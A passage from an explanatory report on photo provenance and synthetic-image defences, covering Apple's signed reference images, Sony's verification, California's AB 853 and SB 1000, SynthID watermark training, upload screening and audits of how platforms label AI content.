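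Apple calls the signed raw data a digital negative. If the owner chooses, the phone sends it to Apple's servers, which check the signature and turn the data into a viewable picture with as little processing as possible. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains that the owner then has two pictures, a normal photograph to edit freely and a reference image of what the sensor captured. A person erased from the normal photograph still appears in the reference image, so viewers can see the effect of an edit without a record of each step.

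Apple Reference Image is the closest any company has come to the iPhone that Doronichev imagined, but it has no public ledger. Apple's servers put the same signature on every reference image, so outsiders cannot tell whether two images came from the same phone. Tsai (2026), in *Apple Reference Image*, quotes Apple as saying that it can revoke a single photograph or all photographs from one sensor. The shared signature and revocation address the ledger's problems with privacy and forged entries, but they require trust in one company. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers objected that the anonymity guarantee depends on Apple's cloud.

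The developers also asked about photographs of screens. Gregory, who has worked on C2PA and whom Apple briefed before the launch, notes that Apple's servers run an AI model on the raw data to look for signs of fraud. Apple's system therefore uses a kind of detector as well as signatures, though Apple's paper does not specify whether the model looks for screens. Sony advertises a check that the subject was three-dimensional and not an image on a screen. Its system follows C2PA and, as of December 2026, covers still images but not video. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that individual photographers can now use it with a paid licence.

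### California's rule for 2028

All of these systems are voluntary. In October 2025, California enacted AB 853, which will require makers of capture devices to offer something similar. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists still and video cameras, voice recorders, and phones with built-in cameras or microphones among the devices the act covers.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.3* covers devices first produced for sale in the state on or after 1 January 2028. Makers must give users the option of a hidden disclosure containing the maker's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date of creation or alteration. The device must add this disclosure by default. Makers have to comply only as far as is technically feasible.

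Consumer Reports' *California Governor signs key artificial intelligence transparency bill into law* presents the duty as a way to mark authentic content when it is created. TechNet (2025), leading a coalition of industry groups, had argued that a mandate was premature while C2PA and similar bodies were still developing their standards. Apple's decision a year later to build its own system lends some support to that objection. But the law does not take effect for cameras until 2028, and a default setting would reach many people who would never turn on a special mode. A more serious limitation is that the required details do not include a signature. Unless makers add one, the details will be as easy to forge as ordinary metadata, and the rule will do little against deliberate deception.

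### Whether provenance should come first

Better generators make detection harder, but they don't help a forger produce a valid signature. To get one, a forger has to break into a device or photograph a screen, and device makers can try to prevent both. This is the best reason to invest in provenance before detection. Signatures can also help people who no longer believe anything they see online, because a valid signature is evidence that a photo is real, while a detector can at best report no sign of a fake.

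An activist who expects people to deny that their footage is real can benefit from signing it, even if no other camera does. Gregory recalls that his human-rights group, WITNESS, began building tools for trustworthy capture about fifteen years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from places such as Syria as false.

Most pictures will remain unsigned for years. Apple's mode is optional and works only with the main camera of its two most expensive new models, Sony charges for a licence, and Nikon's service is offline. California's rule exempts devices first produced before 2028, and many of them will still be in use in the 2030s. Important pictures of an attack or a disaster often come from a passer-by with an old phone, and may reach the public as screenshots. If people learn to treat unsigned pictures as fake, they will dismiss much genuine evidence, especially from those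 who cannot afford a recent device.

The reply is convincing against a ledger meant to cover every real photograph, because the ledger's main advantage over signed files is that a missing entry would be meaningful. It is much weaker against signing by journalists, investigators and others who know that someone will challenge their pictures. Signing can help them now if checking tools look for revoked certificates and platforms preserve the record. Erokhin and Komendantova conclude that people will still need detectors and human judgement alongside provenance for everything else, including nearly all pictures from the past.

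## Watermarks, platform labels and screening at upload

Few cameras sign their photographs so far, but most pictures that reach a large audience pass through some company's servers first. Doronichev wanted companies to check pictures at that point. He described Optic as "an airport X-ray machine for digital content" that marketplaces, dating apps and social networks could run on uploads. He is not known to have publicly discussed watermarks, C2PA or platform labels by name, so the comparison between them and his approach is not his.

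### The airport X-ray

Doronichev's model was YouTube, whose screening system, he told Business of Biotech, in effect watches every uploaded video and very quickly decides what to do with it, whether it shows cats or violence. Optic meant to check several things in one pass. According to Decential, these included whether an item was made by a machine, whether someone already held the copyright, and whether it contained violence or pornography. On dating apps and social networks, he mainly wanted to authenticate profile photos.

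Screening at upload checks every file, just as an airport scans every bag because it can't rely on passengers to declare weapons. It needs no cooperation from the person who made the file or the company behind the generator. It can also stop a fake before anyone sees it, whereas someone who checks a picture with AI or Not has usually seen it already.

The comparison with airport screening is weaker when the machine finds something. An airport officer can open a suspicious bag and look inside, but a moderator has no such way to settle doubts about a picture. If a platform received ten million pictures a day, with the same share of fakes as the earlier collection of 10,000, a detector with 95% accuracy would wrongly flag 490,000 real ones a day. Most synthetic pictures are also harmless, unlike a weapon in a bag. A platform therefore could not reasonably delete everything its detector flags.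 It would need other evidence, such as the account's history, or a milder response, such as a label.

Speed is another constraint. Erokhin and Komendantova explain that small detectors are fast enough for a first pass over uploads but are less accurate and cope worse with unfamiliar material. Larger detectors are generally too slow to run constantly on live streams unless a quicker check selects what they examine. This saves computing power, but any fake the quick check misses never reaches the larger detector.

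Airports also control every route to the plane, but someone whose fake is blocked on one site can post it on another, or send it through an encrypted chat that the company running it can't read.

### Driving licences at banks

Banks must establish who their customers are, a duty known as "know your customer", and many let new customers upload a picture of a driving licence. Optic tried its detector at that step, but Doronichev gave no figures for the results. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis *SB 1000* (2026) cites a December 2024 FBI warning that generative AI could make identity documents much easier to counterfeit. The FBI also warned of fake profiles on dating sites and social media, the other places Doronichev wanted to screen.

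Detectors are better suited to banks than to social networks. A bank can respond to a flag by asking for a second document or a video call, so a false positive delays an honest customer but does not determine the outcome. Licences also look much alike, so the detector does not have to handle the changes of subject that can ruin its accuracy. And the bank receives the file from the customer, before strangers have compressed and reposted it.

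But a detector of generated images can't catch all identity fraud at a bank, because a criminal can also alter a licence in Photoshop or upload a stolen one. Kvitnitsky told Decential in 2023 that AI or Not was developing products that would compare customers' faces with those of criminals and politically exposed people, whom banks normally look up by name. The products would also check for tampering by AI or other means.

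Watermarks would add little protection here, because a forger can choose a generator that doesn't add one.

### How a generator marks its output

Google's watermark for images, SynthID, uses two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, *SynthID-Image*, 2025). After a generator makes a picture, the encoder changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice. The decoder can later examine a copy and compute a score indicating whether those changes are present.

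Engineers train the networks to keep the mark readable after ordinary handling. Call the original picture x and the marked version f(x), and let τ be a randomly chosen alteration, such as compression. The decoder g should answer +1 for a marked picture and −1 for an unmarked one, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. Training looks for the encoder and decoder that make this sum as small as possible on average:

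ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1)

The first term penalises missed marks and the second penalises false positives. Training also has to keep d(x, f(x)), a measure of the visible difference between the two versions, at or below a limit ε. Raising ε allows a stronger mark that survives heavier alteration, but people may start to see it.

Automatic measures of a watermark's visibility are unreliable, so Google's team compared original and marked pictures side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. They usually aimed for a success rate between 40% and 60%, since guessing would give 50%. Black-and-white photographs, logos and sparse drawings were harder to mark invisibly than ordinary photographs.

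After training, engineers choose the score at which the decoder reports a mark, based on how many false positives they will accept. The mark can also carry a payload, a short string of bits that can, for example, distinguish one generator from another. A longer payload makes it harder to keep the mark both invisible and robust.

Some other watermarks are added during generation and need not reduce image quality. But they depend on the design of a particular generator, and Google wanted one system for all its current and future models. By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames with SynthID. OpenAI now puts SynthID in images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API, together with C2PA metadata, which can hold more detail but is easier to lose.

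### What a mark shows

Detectors rely on side effects of generation, which can change with each new model. A watermark is a signal that a company adds on purpose and can keep the same when it releases a new generator. Watermark readers can also have a very low false-positive rate, which Gowal and colleagues set at 0.1% in their comparison of watermarks.

At that rate, a watermark reader would wrongly flag about ten of the 9,800 real pictures in the earlier collection of 10,000. If half of the 200 fakes carried a readable mark, about 91% of the pictures it flagged would be fake, compared with 28% for a detector with 95% accuracy. But it would miss the other 100 fakes, while the detector would miss only ten.

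A mark is therefore good evidence that a particular company's tool made or altered a picture, but it doesn't show that anyone is using the picture to deceive. OpenAI warns people who use its checking page that a match does not confirm that an image is accurate or presented in the right context.

A missing watermark is much weaker evidence than a detected one. Suppose half the pictures a fact-checker receives are fake and half of those fakes carry a mark. A picture without a mark still has a one-in-three chance of being fake. The chance is probably higher for pictures meant to deceive, because their makers have a reason to avoid generators that add marks. Kvitnitsky told Decential in 2023 that open-source models worried him more than DALL-E or Midjourney because they were already in circulation without safeguards. SynthID's encoder runs after generation, and someone running an open model on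 their own computer could leave out such a step.

People can also try to remove a mark, or to forge one on a genuine photograph. Forgery could discredit real evidence, which would add to the general disbelief that Doronichev feared. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and try to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. One defence is to limit how often anyone can query the watermark reader, since attackers can use its results to check their progress. Opening a reader to the public makes it useful to more people, including attackers. When Gowal and colleagues wrote, only trusted testers could use Google's verification service.

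### How often platforms label synthetic posts

A platform can base its labels on what uploaders disclose, on watermarks, on Content Credentials or on a detector. Someone trying to deceive people won't disclose anything, and the detector will flag many real pictures. It would make sense to look for watermarks and credentials first, then run a detector on whatever has neither. Watermark readers can therefore be part of the upload check that Doronichev wanted. *SynthID-Image* anticipates that watermark readers will eventually check most of the content people share on the web.

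Platforms often miss even the signals that generators provide. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, made 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube for an audit published in October 2025. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no other AI videos, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label material from their own generators.

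Indicator's follow-up, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026), used more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images (14%) and was the only platform that had not improved.

Some of the failures came from companies using different signals. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. Instagram recognised some pictures from Meta AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta marked these pictures with a metadata field that IPTC maintains, apparently without adding Content Credentials.

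Both audits were fairly easy tests because they used generators from large companies that had promised to mark their output. Platforms would have less to detect if a forger used a generator that doesn't do this. The percentages probably overstate how often platforms label fakes that someone has tried to hide.

Labels may also change what people believe about unlabelled content. Josh Becker, the state senator behind California's labelling law, argued in the committee's analysis of SB 1000 that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect, whether or not this is true. He cited no experiment, so the size of the effect is unclear. But the audits show why it would be a mistake to assume that unlabelled content is authentic. If a platform labels 14% of the 200 fakes in the collection of 10,000 pictures and none of the real ones, the chance that an unlabelled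 picture is fake falls only from 2% to 1.7%. If it labels 67% of the fakes, the chance falls to 0.7%. Better labelling makes a missing label stronger evidence that a picture is real, but it may also make people more likely to trust the fakes that still get through.

### Marking and labelling laws

The European Union and California introduced duties for AI companies on 2 August 2026. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* explains that the 82 companies that signed the relevant section of the EU's code of practice agreed to provide a public tool for recognising their output. Companies that did not sign still had to make their output detectable in some way by 2 December 2026 if they offered their products in the EU. EU rules have also required disclosure of deepfakes and AI-generated advertisements since August. Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently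 Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* puts the maximum fines at €15 million or 3% of global revenue.

California's law at first covered only generators with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 removed that threshold when it took effect on 30 September 2026. Under the text published by CalMatters (2026), companies must, as far as technically feasible, put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create or alter. The disclosure must identify the company, the system and its version, the time and date, and whether the system created or altered the item. That last detail would help with pictures like Đuđić's AI-enhanced family photograph. Minor changes such as cropping and sharpening need no disclosure.

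The disclosure must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, a much stricter standard than California's rule for cameras. Companies must provide a free public tool for reading it, though they may reasonably limit access to prevent misuse. They no longer have to offer users an optional visible label. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, so one violation that continued for a year would cost about $1.8 million, which a large AI company could easily afford.

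Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes the chairs of the European working group on marking as saying that their rules align with California's. Early compliance was poor. In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS examined 13 companies whose generators were popular enough to meet California's original threshold. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public tool for checking their output, and only one of the other six had a tool that recognised all the test images from its own generator. Someone checking a suspicious picture may have to try several companies' tools, although California allows companies to direct users to a shared one.

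California's next duties begin on 1 January 2027, when large platforms must detect provenance data and tell users when it shows that content is AI-generated, according to LexBlog. They must also let users inspect the data. A further rule, quoted in GovBuddy's *AB 2713*, forbids them from knowingly stripping such data, to the extent technically feasible. The rules cover platforms with more than two million monthly users, including messaging services that let someone send an item to more than 100 people at once. They could therefore apply to some of the private groups where small fakes escape public scrutiny. But platforms can ignore signals that don't work with widely adopted standards.

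From the same date, sites that offer AI models for download will be banned from knowingly making available systems that don't meet the disclosure requirements, according to Mayer Brown. This may reduce the supply of new generators that don't mark their output, but it won't remove the copies people already have. Platforms will still need detectors to find fakes made with those copies.
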